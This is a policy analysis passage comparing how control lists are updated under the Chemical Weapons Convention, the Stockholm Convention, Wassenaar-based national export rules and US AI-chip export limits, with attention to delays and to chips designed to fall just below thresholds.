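
The treaty does not explain what states must declare after members add a chemical to Schedule 1, so the Secretariat worked this out from the rules for new members and new facilities. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state with an undeclared facility already working on the new chemicals had to declare it by 2 October 2020 if the work was to continue in 2021. An inspection would follow as soon as possible. Starting on 7 June 2020, states also had to notify the OPCW of transfers of the chemicals.

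The Secretariat also relaxed the rule that normally requires states to give 180 days' notice before changing a declared Schedule 1 facility. Some facilities might already have made changes to work on the new chemicals, and applying the rule strictly could have forced them to stop for six months. The Secretariat let them continue if the state updated its declaration by 2 October.

The long wait before a change takes effect gives states time to prepare, but they can also use it to avoid declaring a facility. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, a state did not have to declare a facility it had dismantled before the new entries took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, Russia announced the demolition of the research centre at Shikhany where Soviet chemists are said to have developed the Novichoks. Russia said the reason was that it had finished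 destroying its declared chemical weapons.

### The 2021 decision on aerosolised sedatives

In December 2021 the Conference dealt with another group of chemicals without changing the schedules. The treaty permits the use of some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and states had disagreed for years about whether this included spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. Russian forces had used a gas containing such drugs to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died.

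The Conference decided by a vote, with Russia opposed, that using such chemicals in aerosol form is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose, this decision was enough to place the practice under the general ban, without a proposal under Article XV or a 180-day wait.

This was a reinterpretation, like the American policy on drones under the Missile Technology Control Regime, but the members made it together rather than one state acting alone. It also avoided putting widely used medicines in a schedule, which would have imposed reporting duties on the companies that make them. The disadvantage is that states do not have to declare stocks of these drugs or open them to routine inspection. A government that voted against the decision may also dispute that the majority's reading of the treaty binds it.

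### Whether the schedules still lag behind the science

Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the 2019 decisions but argued they were incomplete. In April 2020 they recommended replacing the single compound in entry 15 with its whole family, adding the Novichok family that the schedules still omitted, and surveying other known carbamates. The agent used against Alexei Navalny that August combined features of entries 14 and 15 and seems to have come from the omitted family.

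Kelle draws a different lesson from the Navalny case. He thinks further listings may help inspectors catch up with a known agent, but that no list will ever be complete. He recommended that members reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference and make clear that it covers more than warfare between states.

There are also reasons to be cautious about adding entries. During the debates on the Novichok proposals, members repeatedly worried that publishing details would help others make the agents. The science was also uncertain. Costanzi and Koblentz acknowledge that recent computer studies conflicted with the very high toxicity reported by Vil Mirzayanov, the former Soviet programme chemist.

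The general ban gives members at least a legal basis for complaint when a chemical is unscheduled. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members used the treaty's consultation procedure to ask Russia about the Navalny poisoning, which involved an unscheduled agent. Russia's reply did not address their questions, and the members had not taken the matter further by the time Kelle wrote.

A listing would not have made Russia answer either, and a government with a secret programme is unlikely to declare it. Listing is more useful for detecting chemicals and controlling trade. After the 2019 decisions, the Council approved adding data on newly listed chemicals to the database that OPCW inspectors use to identify samples, and the Australia Group added the precursors to its export list.

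The simplified procedure accounts for only a small part of the delay in listing Novichoks. Soviet chemists reportedly began developing them in the 1970s, but no member formally proposed listing them until October 2018.

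## The Stockholm Convention's review committee and its criteria for listing chemicals

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants also lists the chemicals it controls in annexes, but it gives its members more guidance on what belongs there. The treaty sets screening criteria, several of them numerical, and provides for a committee of experts to apply them. It covers carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living tissue, travel long distances and cause harm. The best known are the insecticide DDT and PCBs, oily liquids once common in electrical equipment.

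Governments adopted the Convention in May 2001, and it entered into force three years later. It has 186 parties, including China, India, Russia and the EU. The United States signed but has not ratified it. Parties must end the production and use of chemicals in Annex A and restrict those in Annex B. They must also reduce releases of the chemicals in Annex C, which are unintended by-products of processes such as burning waste.

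The annexes began with 12 chemicals, known as the "dirty dozen". The parties added nine more in 2009 and have since added between one and three at a time. *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), from the environmental negotiations reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin, counts 19 additions from 2009 onward. That count seems to omit three chemicals listed in 2023. Including those and three more listed in 2025, the total is 37.

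### From nomination to listing

Article 8 of the treaty, reproduced in the Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2020), sets out the procedure:

1. A party nominates a chemical by sending the Secretariat the information that Annex D requires.
2. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee screens the chemical against the criteria in Annex D.
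3. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile under Annex E. It must decide whether the chemical is likely, because of how far it travels, to cause significant harm that warrants global action.
4. If so, the committee writes a risk management evaluation under Annex F, which analyses the possible ways of controlling the chemical.
5. The committee recommends whether the parties should consider listing the chemical, and in which annex.
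6. The Conference of the Parties decides whether to list it and on what terms.

The committee meets once a year and normally needs at least one meeting for each of a chemical's three reviews. Governments, companies and campaigners can comment on the drafts between meetings.

The treaty has rules for handling incomplete evidence at two steps. In step 3, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". In step 6, the parties must decide "in a precautionary manner", taking account of any scientific uncertainty. A government can still oppose a listing by arguing that the evidence is weak, but it cannot claim that the treaty requires proof.

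The appeals process also favours parties that nominate chemicals. If the committee sets a proposal aside, a party can ask it to reconsider, and if the committee sets it aside again, the party can take the matter to the Conference, which may order the review to continue. A government that thinks the committee was wrong to advance a chemical has no equivalent appeal and has to wait for the final decision.

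### The criteria in Annex D

A nominated chemical must meet criteria for four properties. For three of them, Annex D sets a numerical threshold and also allows other ways to qualify.

| Property | Numerical test | Other ways to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that it lasts long enough to justify review |
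| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from living things |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if it moves mainly through air | Worrying levels measured far from any source, or monitoring data showing that it may have travelled |
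| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that point to possible harm |

A half-life is the time in which half of a substance breaks down. If a chemical's half-life in water is exactly two months, about 1.6% of a spill would remain after a year, and if its half-life in soil is six months, a quarter would. Kow compares how much of a chemical dissolves in octanol, a stand-in for body fat, with how much dissolves in water. At a log Kow of 5, the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times higher. The two-day limit for air roughly indicates how far a chemical can travel, because a wind of 5 metres per second would carry it about 860 kilometres in that time.

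Brominated dioxins, by-products of burning plastics that contain certain flame retardants, show how the criteria work. *اجتماع أممي مرتقب في روما يبحث التأثيرات السلبية للملوثات العضوية الثابتة*, an August 2026 dispatch from the Emirati news agency WAM, summarises a UN report on them. Their half-lives exceed two months in water and six months in soil, so they meet both numerical tests for persistence. The dispatch doesn't give the ratio of their concentration in fish to that in water, but it reports that they settle in human fat and breast milk and take one to eleven years to leave the body. Such evidence can satisfy the bioaccumulation criterion without the 5,000-fold figure.

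Researchers have found brominated dioxins in pilot whales around the Faroe Islands and in Antarctic soil, which is evidence of long-range transport. They have also found them in Baltic seals, but this is weaker evidence because industrial countries surround the Baltic. On harm, the report estimates that some people's intake from food, especially small children's, exceeds the European Food Safety Authority's weekly limit of 2 picograms per kilogram of body weight.

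The group of chemicals passed the screening, but the committee could not agree on the risk profile in autumn 2025 and postponed the decision until September 2026. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, members wanted more evidence of a link between long-range transport and effects on human health. The experts disagreed about how much harm is "significant" and when global action is "warranted", which no number defines. The numbers in Annex D only describe how long a chemical lasts and where it goes.

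### Who votes and who is bound

The committee has 31 members. Governments nominate experts in assessing or managing chemicals, and the Conference appoints the members so that the world's regions are fairly represented. They try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which is 21 votes if all 31 vote.

The Conference also seeks consensus first. If it can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting can add a chemical to Annex A, B or C. If every party voted, blocking a listing would take 47 votes, whereas a single state can block one in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

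The United Nations then notifies every party, and the listing takes effect one year later. During that year, any party may opt out by giving written notice that it cannot accept the change, and it may withdraw the notice at any time. A party that stays silent is therefore bound, as it is under tacit approval in chemical arms control, but here the Conference must first adopt the listing.

When they joined, some states used Article 25(4) of the treaty to declare that no change to Annexes A, B or C would bind them until they ratified it. Other parties are bound unless they opt out. Requiring ratification can delay a listing by years. The parties adopted the listing of the insecticide endosulfan in 2011, for example, but it entered into force for Canada only on 1 August 2022, along with others from 2015, 2017 and 2019 (Government of Canada, 2022).

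Under the trade rules, a state that has not accepted a listing counts as a non-member for that chemical. Other parties may export the chemical to it only if it certifies each year how it will use the chemical and commits to limiting releases. Once no party has an exemption left for a chemical in Annex A, parties may export it only for safe disposal.

The criteria are much harder to change than the lists. An amendment to Annex D, E or F needs consensus and binds all parties, with no right to opt out. The consensus rule stops a majority from rewriting the criteria to fit a chemical it wants to ban, but it also lets a single government keep an outdated numerical limit in place. The alternative ways to meet the criteria reduce that risk, since the committee can accept newer kinds of evidence without an amendment.

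### Ten years for one chemical and two for another

Two listings show how much the pace can vary. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins are industrial chemicals used in products such as metalworking fluids and plastics. Perfluorohexane sulfonic acid (PFHxS), one of the chemicals often called "forever chemicals", has been used in firefighting foam and stain-resistant textiles.

| Step | Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | PFHxS |
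|---|---|---|
| Nomination | 2006 | 2017 |
| Committee recommends listing | 2016 | 2019 |
| Conference decides | May 2017 | June 2022 |
| Takes effect for most parties | December 2018 | November 2023 |
| Exemptions | Several | None |

Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the committee's ten years on the paraffins partly to how widely industry used them. The committee completed all three reviews of PFHxS in about two years, close to the minimum for a body that meets annually. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022) records that PFHxS was the only chemical awaiting a decision at that conference. The same criteria applied to both chemicals, so economic importance probably explains more of the difference than the wording of Annex D.

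Much of the delay over PFHxS came after the experts had finished. The Conference normally meets every two years, and the pandemic postponed the decision further. The United Nations (2022) sent its notice on 16 November, five months after the conference, and the one-year period began only then. Even the faster listing took about six and a half years in all.

A process that takes six and a half years is tolerable for chemicals, whose half-lives do not change, but it would leave a compute threshold far out of date.

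### The 2025 listings and their exemptions

At their conference in Geneva in April and May 2025, the parties added three entries to Annex A, all with specific exemptions that let a party continue a named use for a limited time. To use an exemption, a party must enter its name in a public register. Unless the parties set another date, an exemption expires five years after the listing takes effect, and they can extend it by up to five years.

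The EU nominated chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, in 2021. According to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, the Indian pesticide manufacturers' association led strong opposition to the listing with the Indian government's support. Most of the bargaining in Geneva was about exemptions. Delegates ruled out a general exemption for farming and instead considered specific combinations of crop and pest. They also exempted the control of locusts, leaf-cutting ants and cattle ticks, and the protection of building foundations against termites. The listing has 22 exemptions in total, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*.

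Many governments had asked for exemptions that the committee had not recommended. Some delegates objected that these requests bypassed scientific review, because the committee had already examined the case for exemptions. Others replied that their farmers had no proven alternative and that food supplies were at stake. Both points have some force, because committee members may not know which pests resist the substitutes in a particular country, and a government that takes its request straight to the Conference does not have to show the experts its evidence.

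The second entry covers medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which have slightly longer molecules than the paraffins listed in 2017. The committee proposed defining them as chains of 14 to 17 carbon atoms with at least 45% chlorine by weight (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). Producers have a reason to make a version with 44% under such a limit, and the committee also proposed a strategy to disclose and phase down production below it. In Geneva the parties reopened the definition. They also agreed on a long list of exemptions, including conveyor belts in underground coal mines, some flexible PVC used in construction, and metalworking fluids. Certain paints for ammunition may contain the paraffins until 2041.

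The third entry, long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which repel water and grease, caused less argument. The exemptions are mainly for semiconductors in replacement parts and for spare parts for vehicles no longer in mass production. The listing covers a whole family, so the parties asked the Secretariat to compile an indicative list of the substances in it. The committee already reviews similar lists for two related families. Such a list helps customs officers and companies, and officials can update it without changing the annex.

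The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) notified the parties of all three listings later that year, which started the one-year period for opting out.

### Where the politics returns

Criteria alone do not decide whether a chemical is listed, and the strongest evidence comes from the Rotterdam Convention, whose members met in Geneva during the same fortnight. That treaty requires exporting countries to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept a listed chemical, but it does not ban any chemicals. It also has written criteria and an expert committee, but a listing needs consensus. Days after the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, Russia blocked its listing under the Rotterdam Convention, arguing that it did not meet the criteria. SDG Knowledge Hub's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible* quotes an analysis that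 calls this "especially galling" for some delegates.

Chrysotile asbestos shows even more clearly that parties do not have to list a chemical that meets the criteria. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention settled the scientific question in 2006, when they agreed that it met the listing criteria. In 2025 six of them still opposed listing it, and the others could only put it on the agenda for the next conference.

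The Stockholm Convention probably does better than the Rotterdam Convention at listing chemicals because a lone opponent knows that the other parties can outvote it, even though they usually settle on a text by consensus. The voting rule may not be the only reason, however. Stockholm delegates can also offer exemptions and opt-outs, which make a listing easier to accept for governments that dislike it, while Rotterdam delegates have few concessions to offer.

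The parties can also add exemptions after they have listed a chemical. In 2023 they listed UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The committee had expected aircraft makers to switch to alternatives before the ban took effect, but many countries were still waiting for aircraft that contained UV-328. Several governments opted out of the listing so they could accept delivery. In 2025 Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for aircraft tape, adhesives and coatings, and the parties agreed to one that would expire by the end of 2030.

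Nobody had reopened a listing in this way before. Critics feared that companies would stay silent during the committee's review and ask for relief afterwards. The title of Down To Earth's interview with Giulia Carlini, *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, reflects the same concern. The parties shared it, and a second decision "strongly urges" them not to use the amendment procedure again to add exemptions after the committee and the Conference have considered a chemical. The decision does not forbid this, so another government with a grounded fleet could cite the case as a precedent.

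At the same conference, South Korea obtained four more years, until June 2030, to use two older forever chemicals in firefighting foam. One of them, PFOA, had been on the list since 2019.

Political disputes can also disrupt appointments to the committee. In 2025 two governments in the Central and Eastern European group blocked the region's nominations for expert posts, so the Conference received none. It also deferred the election of the committee's next chair. The experts are supposed to judge the science independently of the Conference, but governments must first agree to appoint them.

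Even so, the criteria change what governments argue about. A country that wants to keep selling chlorpyrifos has to dispute the evidence on its half-life or name the crops and pests for which it needs more time. Naming them produces a public list with an expiry date for each use. This is weaker than an immediate ban but more transparent than a veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### When industry switches to a similar chemical

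Listing a chemical can create demand for a closely related one that nobody has reviewed. The parties listed decaBDE, a flame retardant, in 2017. Norway has now nominated DBDPE, whose production has grown over the past decade largely because manufacturers use it in place of decaBDE, according to the National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*. The EU imports between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes of DBDPE a year. The EU has nominated another flame retardant, TBPH. Both chemicals were due for their first screening at the committee's meeting in Rome on 21–25 September 2026. The agenda also included the revised risk profile for brominated dioxins.

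The drafters foresaw this problem and, in Article 3, required countries that assess new pesticides and industrial chemicals to regulate with the aim of preventing new ones that meet the Annex D criteria. These countries should also consider the criteria, where appropriate, when they assess chemicals already in use. A government can thus act on the criteria years before the committee reaches a chemical. Canada and Australia have already adopted or announced bans on DBDPE, with exemptions. Other governments have left it on the market while they wait for the review. Reviews of its predecessor's generation of chemicals took two to ten years.

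## How long national law takes to follow an international list change

An international decision to add a product to a list binds companies only once national law applies it. Until then, customs officers and courts use the list in the national statute or regulation, even if an international body has published a newer one. Even a binding treaty such as the Chemical Weapons Convention places its duties on states, which must then impose them on their own companies. The implementation lag is the time between the international decision and the day national law applies it. For the Wassenaar Arrangement's yearly changes, it has usually been about a year.

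### How governments adopt a change

The quickest method is automatic reference, in which a national law refers to the current international list instead of containing its own. Canada proposed this for chemical weapons in March 2020, when its statute contained a copy of the treaty's original schedules. According to WorldECR's *Canada adds Salisbury attack chemicals to control list* (2020), the government wanted to delete the copy and make clear that the correct list was the one on the OPCW's website.

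Other governments amend their own lists each time the international list changes. In Britain, ministers do this by regulations, under powers Parliament has already given them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security issues a rule amending the Commerce Control List.

The European Commission amends the EU's dual-use list by delegated act, after consulting experts from the member states. When the two-month objection period ends, the Commission publishes the list, which normally takes effect the next day. The list applies directly in every member state, as Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists* notes, so all 27 countries change their controls on the same day.

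The European Commission's power to do this ran for five years from September 2021, and the Commission had to report on its use at least nine months before the period ended. The Commission requested a tacit extension of another five years in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months after that deadline.

### Delays after Wassenaar plenaries

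The American dates below come mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published 2020* (2020), a list of that year's rules, and from its rules adopting the 2021 and 2022 decisions. The EU dates come from the Commission's report and other official notices. Those for the 2021 and 2022 plenaries are based on the assumption that, as usual, an act adopted in the autumn contains the previous year's decisions. EU lists applied directly in Britain until the end of 2020.

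| Plenary | Who applied the changes | Applied from | Approximate delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | EU, including the UK | 15 December 2018 | 12 |
| 2018 | United States, some new technologies | 23 May 2019 | 5 |
| 2018 | EU, including the UK | 31 December 2019 | 13 |
| 2018 | United States, the rest | 11 September 2020 | 21 |
| 2019 | United States, six new technologies | 5 October 2020 | 10 |
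| 2019 | EU and UK | 15 December 2020 | 12 |
| 2021 | United States, four new technologies | 15 August 2022 | 8 |
| 2021 | EU | 12 January 2023 | 13 |
| 2021 | United States, most of the rest | 24 February 2023 | 14 |
| 2022 | United States | 18 October 2023 | 10 |
| 2022 | EU | 16 December 2023 | 12 |
| 2023 | EU | 8 November 2024 | 11 |
| 2024 | EU | 15 November 2025 | 11 |
| 2024 | UK | 16 December 2025 | 12 |
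| 2025 | EU | 20 November 2026 | 12 |

The EU takes 11 to 13 months to follow an international list change, while the United States takes anywhere from 5 to 21. The objection period accounts for only a small part of the EU's delay. In eight updates from 2018 to 2025, the new list was published 63 to 91 days after the Commission adopted it. The Commission had usually spent nine or ten months preparing the list before adopting it.

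Some of this preparation is unavoidable, because one act usually combines changes from several regimes, and the 2018 update contained over 200. But the Commission can act much faster when it has a reason to. On 3 May 2022 it adopted a delegated act removing Russia from the EU's general export authorisations, which let companies export certain items without individual licences. The act appeared in the Official Journal the next day, so it cannot have waited the usual two months.

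With delays like those in the table, a compute threshold meant to control a fixed level of capability would be out of date before it took effect. If the compute needed to reach that level fell to a third each year, the threshold would be three times too high after 12 months and almost seven times too high after 21.

### Novichoks in American and Canadian law

National law can lag a binding international decision by months, as it did after the Novichok listing. The listing, a change to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, took effect for all members on 7 June 2020. The United States adopted it 214 days later, on 7 January 2021, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February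 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, 243 days after the treaty date, but does not explain the difference. The treaty gives no member a right to a later date.

From 7 January 2021, an American company could make the new chemicals only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. If it made more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year, it had to submit a yearly declaration, obtain government approval for the facility and admit international inspectors. It had to give 200 days' notice of a new facility of that size. The company also had to report imports and exports of any quantity of these chemicals, and could not trade in them with countries outside the treaty.

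Before that date, the list in the American regulations did not include the Novichoks. If a private laboratory had made 150 grams of one for medical research in the autumn of 2020, the United States would have had to declare the laboratory to the OPCW, but American regulations did not yet require the laboratory to declare its production to the government. The gap was smaller for exports, because the Bureau of Industry and Security classes the chemicals as defence articles, which need an export licence from the State Department. The treaty's general ban on chemical weapons also applied throughout.

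The gap probably had little practical effect. The Bureau estimated that very few, if any, commercial facilities in the United States made the chemicals, and it received no replies when it asked companies in 2019 how a listing would affect them. American policy also largely confines production for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, to Defense Department facilities, which the government could declare without a new rule for companies.

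A Canadian company's position was less clear. The statute's copy of the list did not contain the new chemicals, so a company that relied on it would have concluded that it had nothing to declare. But the government described its bill as "clarifying" the list, which suggests that it already regarded the OPCW's version as the correct one. If so, a company making more than the permitted quantity after 7 June 2020 may have had to declare chemicals that the Canadian statute did not list. A cautious company would have asked the government and declared the chemicals anyway.

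The Australia Group's decision on Novichok precursors was not legally binding, but the United States acted on it faster than on the treaty members' decision to list the Novichoks themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule on the precursors on 17 June 2020, 110 days after the Group's announcement. It took 407 days to act on the treaty decision. For more than six months, American companies therefore faced the new export controls on the precursors but not the new declaration rules for the Novichoks. The EU added the precursors in its yearly update, which took effect 291 days after the Group's announcement (Lester, *EU Commission adopts updated dual-use control list*, 2020).

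A country that copies international decisions into several parts of a regulation can also fail to update one of those parts. The treaty's members reached understandings on the meaning of "production" in 2004 and 2005. The United States changed its specific declaration rules in 2006 but did not revise its general definition to match until the January 2021 rule.

### Eight years for intrusion software

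The entry on intrusion software took far longer to reach American law than any of the changes in the table. Wassenaar members agreed on it in December 2013, and the American controls took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years later. The final rule, published that May, gives the history (Federal Register, 2022).

The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on its May 2015 proposal. Commenters complained that the entries threatened security research, covered more than members had intended, and would require legitimate businesses to get too many licences. The United States then waited for the narrower text that members published in December 2017.

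The flawed text explains the first four years, but the second four are harder to explain. The Bureau did not issue an interim final rule until 21 October 2021, 46 months after members had corrected the entry, and the Federal Register's history includes no reason for the delay. The Bureau may have spent part of the time designing a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows exports to most destinations without an individual licence but has tighter limits for countries of concern, especially for sales to their governments. The EU had adopted most of the 2017 Wassenaar changes by December 2018.

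The interim rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022, but the Bureau postponed it to 7 March to prepare more guidance. The Bureau received only 12 comments this time. One company worried that it would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw with them. The Bureau agreed that companies would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because it wanted to stop people from obtaining the tools on behalf of hostile governments.

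The new controls seem not to have affected most trade. In the existing product categories, American companies made 980 shipments in 2020, and the Bureau calculated that 120 of them, worth about $1.9 million, would need a licence under the rule.

Even after eight years, the interim rule contained mistakes. The Bureau had meant to let companies send certain digital evidence to police and courts in a few countries, but the wording allowed them to send any controlled cybersecurity product. The Bureau had also accidentally deleted the entry for software that analyses communications data obtained from telephone companies. The United States had adopted that entry in October 2020, before most other 2019 decisions, because it considered the technology essential to national security. The final rule restored the entry on 26 May 2022, after it had apparently been missing for 80 days.

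### What happens while national lists differ

When members add a restriction, companies in a country that has not yet updated its law can keep selling without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations updated to reflect multilateral regime changes* describes four technologies that the United States began to control on 15 August 2022. They included software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer type that allows smaller and more efficient circuits. If the EU added the four technologies with the other 2021 decisions, European companies did not need a licence under the EU list for about five more months. A government could still have stopped a particular sale under national controls or a catch-all rule.

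When members relax a control, companies in countries that are slow to adopt the change are at a disadvantage. The EU list that took effect on 31 December 2019 exempted certain foams that absorb electromagnetic waves, one of the Wassenaar changes described by Baker McKenzie. The United States adopted the remaining 2018 decisions in September 2020. An American manufacturer of such foam would therefore have needed a licence for about eight months after its European competitors no longer did.

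Two countries can treat the same sale differently when only one has updated its list, even if both governments would judge the buyer the same way. Officials in the country with the newer list examine the buyer and may refuse the sale, while a company in the other country has no reason to apply for a licence, so officials there may not learn of the sale at all. A corporate group with factories in both countries could ship the product from the one that had not yet updated its list.

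Exporters may also struggle to find out which list is in force. On 31 December 2019, Britain's Export Control Joint Unit told companies in *Notice to exporters 2019/17* (2019) to expect the new EU list "in the coming weeks". The EU had already published the list on 30 December, and it took effect in Britain on the day of the notice. The unit announced the change on 8 January 2020.

When delays are long, members also make new decisions before governments have applied the old ones. The United States adopted the last of the 2018 changes nine months after the 2019 plenary. It adopted the first of the 2019 changes 24 days later, and in December 2020 it corrected errors in the rule on the 2018 changes. The EU applied the 2018, 2021 and 2022 decisions each after the next plenary had met. Its list of 15 November 2025 reflected the latest Wassenaar decisions for 20 days, until the Arrangement published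 its next lists on 5 December.

### Ways to shorten the delay

The United States has tried adopting the most urgent changes first. It adopted controls on the new technologies in the 2018 decisions after five months, but took 21 months to adopt the rest. The gap was smaller for the 2021 decisions, where the urgent changes took 8 months and the rest took 14. Splitting the changes makes sense when the urgent ones are new restrictions, but companies then wait longer for any relaxations in the second group.

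The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the 2022 decisions through one interim final rule, which took effect ten months later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual use export controls updated* reports that the bureau asked for comments afterwards on whether companies could keep using a licence exception to send certain supersonic engine technology to close allies. This prevented one disputed question from delaying all the changes.

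The EU has shortened its delay slightly by adopting its lists in September instead of October. Exporters have about two months to check their products against the adopted text while the Parliament and the Council consider it. If the Commission adopted the Wassenaar changes in March, they could take effect by June, about six months after the plenary. The Commission would then need a second act for later decisions by other regimes. Companies would have to check their products more often, as they did in 2023, when the EU published three new lists.

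Automatic reference would remove the delay. The case for it is strongest under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the country is bound anyway and companies would have the treaty's 180-day wait to prepare. But the country could not stop a badly drafted entry. If American law had automatically followed the Wassenaar list, the 2013 text on intrusion software would have applied to American security researchers for four years before members corrected it. A law could reduce this risk by delaying each change for a fixed period and letting the government suspend an entry before it takes effect.

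## United States export limits on AI chips, revised by interim final rule

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of fast AI chips to China, and it has revised the limits repeatedly since then. It did not need other governments' consent, or have to wait for an international decision and copy it into national law. Even so, the first revision came a year after the original limit, and by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of chips designed to fall just below it.

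### Who can change the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limits under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department change the American control list without a vote in Congress. Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and wait before the final rule takes effect. Section 1762 of the Act exempts export rules from these steps, and the general law on rule-making separately exempts rules on military and foreign affairs. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites both exemptions.

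An interim final rule created the chip limits. Controls on chip-making equipment took effect on 7 October, the day the Bureau released the rule, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. The public could comment until 12 December.

Companies asked for more notice and earlier consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The Bureau had consulted its advisory committees of industry experts beforehand but considered a full comment period too slow. The stockpiling argument applies only to new restrictions, because buyers have no reason to rush before a relaxation. However, the Bureau also skipped the comment period when it relaxed its policy in January 2026.

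The Bureau can act even faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter stating that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement binds that company immediately, and the Bureau does not have to publish the letter. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips needed licences for China and Russia, more than a month before it issued the general rule.

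Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. American rules still apply because the United States claims control over foreign-made chips when their makers rely on certain American technology, software or equipment. The United States can therefore restrict a sale from Taiwan to China without Taiwan changing its own list of controlled technologies.

### The October 2022 limit and the chips built below it

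The original entry covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

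Exporters had to calculate a chip's score from its theoretical peak speed, using whichever type of operation gave the highest result. They could ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse calculations, in which a chip skips many of the zeros.

The transfer rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's A100 had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, so officials apparently chose both limits to cover it.

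Since a chip needed a licence only if it met both limits, Nvidia could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below one of them. It lowered the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second and kept the processing speed. The resulting A800 was on sale by November 2022, a month after the rule, and the H800, a similarly modified version of the faster H100, followed in March 2023. Slower connections leave chips idle some of the time in a large cluster, but engineers can recover part of that time by reorganising the work.

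The Bureau received 43 responses to the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. One company complained that it would have to check tens of millions of components, software products and other items. Others objected that the rule did not define an "operation" and that there were several ways to calculate the score. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

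Officials denied that only a few specialists could understand the rule, but they accepted the criticism of the score. They considered publishing a practitioner's guide, as they had done for Adjusted Peak Performance in 2006, but decided to simplify the entry instead. They also removed a vague reference to any other listed item as fast as the controlled chips and made additions to nine named entries in its place.

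### Total processing performance and performance density

The revised rule, released on 17 October 2023, dropped the transfer rate and defined total processing performance (TPP) as:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × b, where M is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length. In each step, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This counts as two operations, so 2 × M is the speed that manufacturers normally publish. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

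The Bureau also added performance density:

Performance density = TPP / A

A is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), counting only those with three-dimensional transistors.

The stricter category covers data-centre chips with at least 4,800 TPP, or with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of 5.92 or more. A lower category covers chips with 2,400 to 4,800 TPP and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with at least 1,600 TPP and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. The table applies both versions of the rule to four chips, assuming that the H800 and H20 have the same die size as the H100.

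| Chip | Speed × bit length = TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Licence for China, October 2022 | Licence for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

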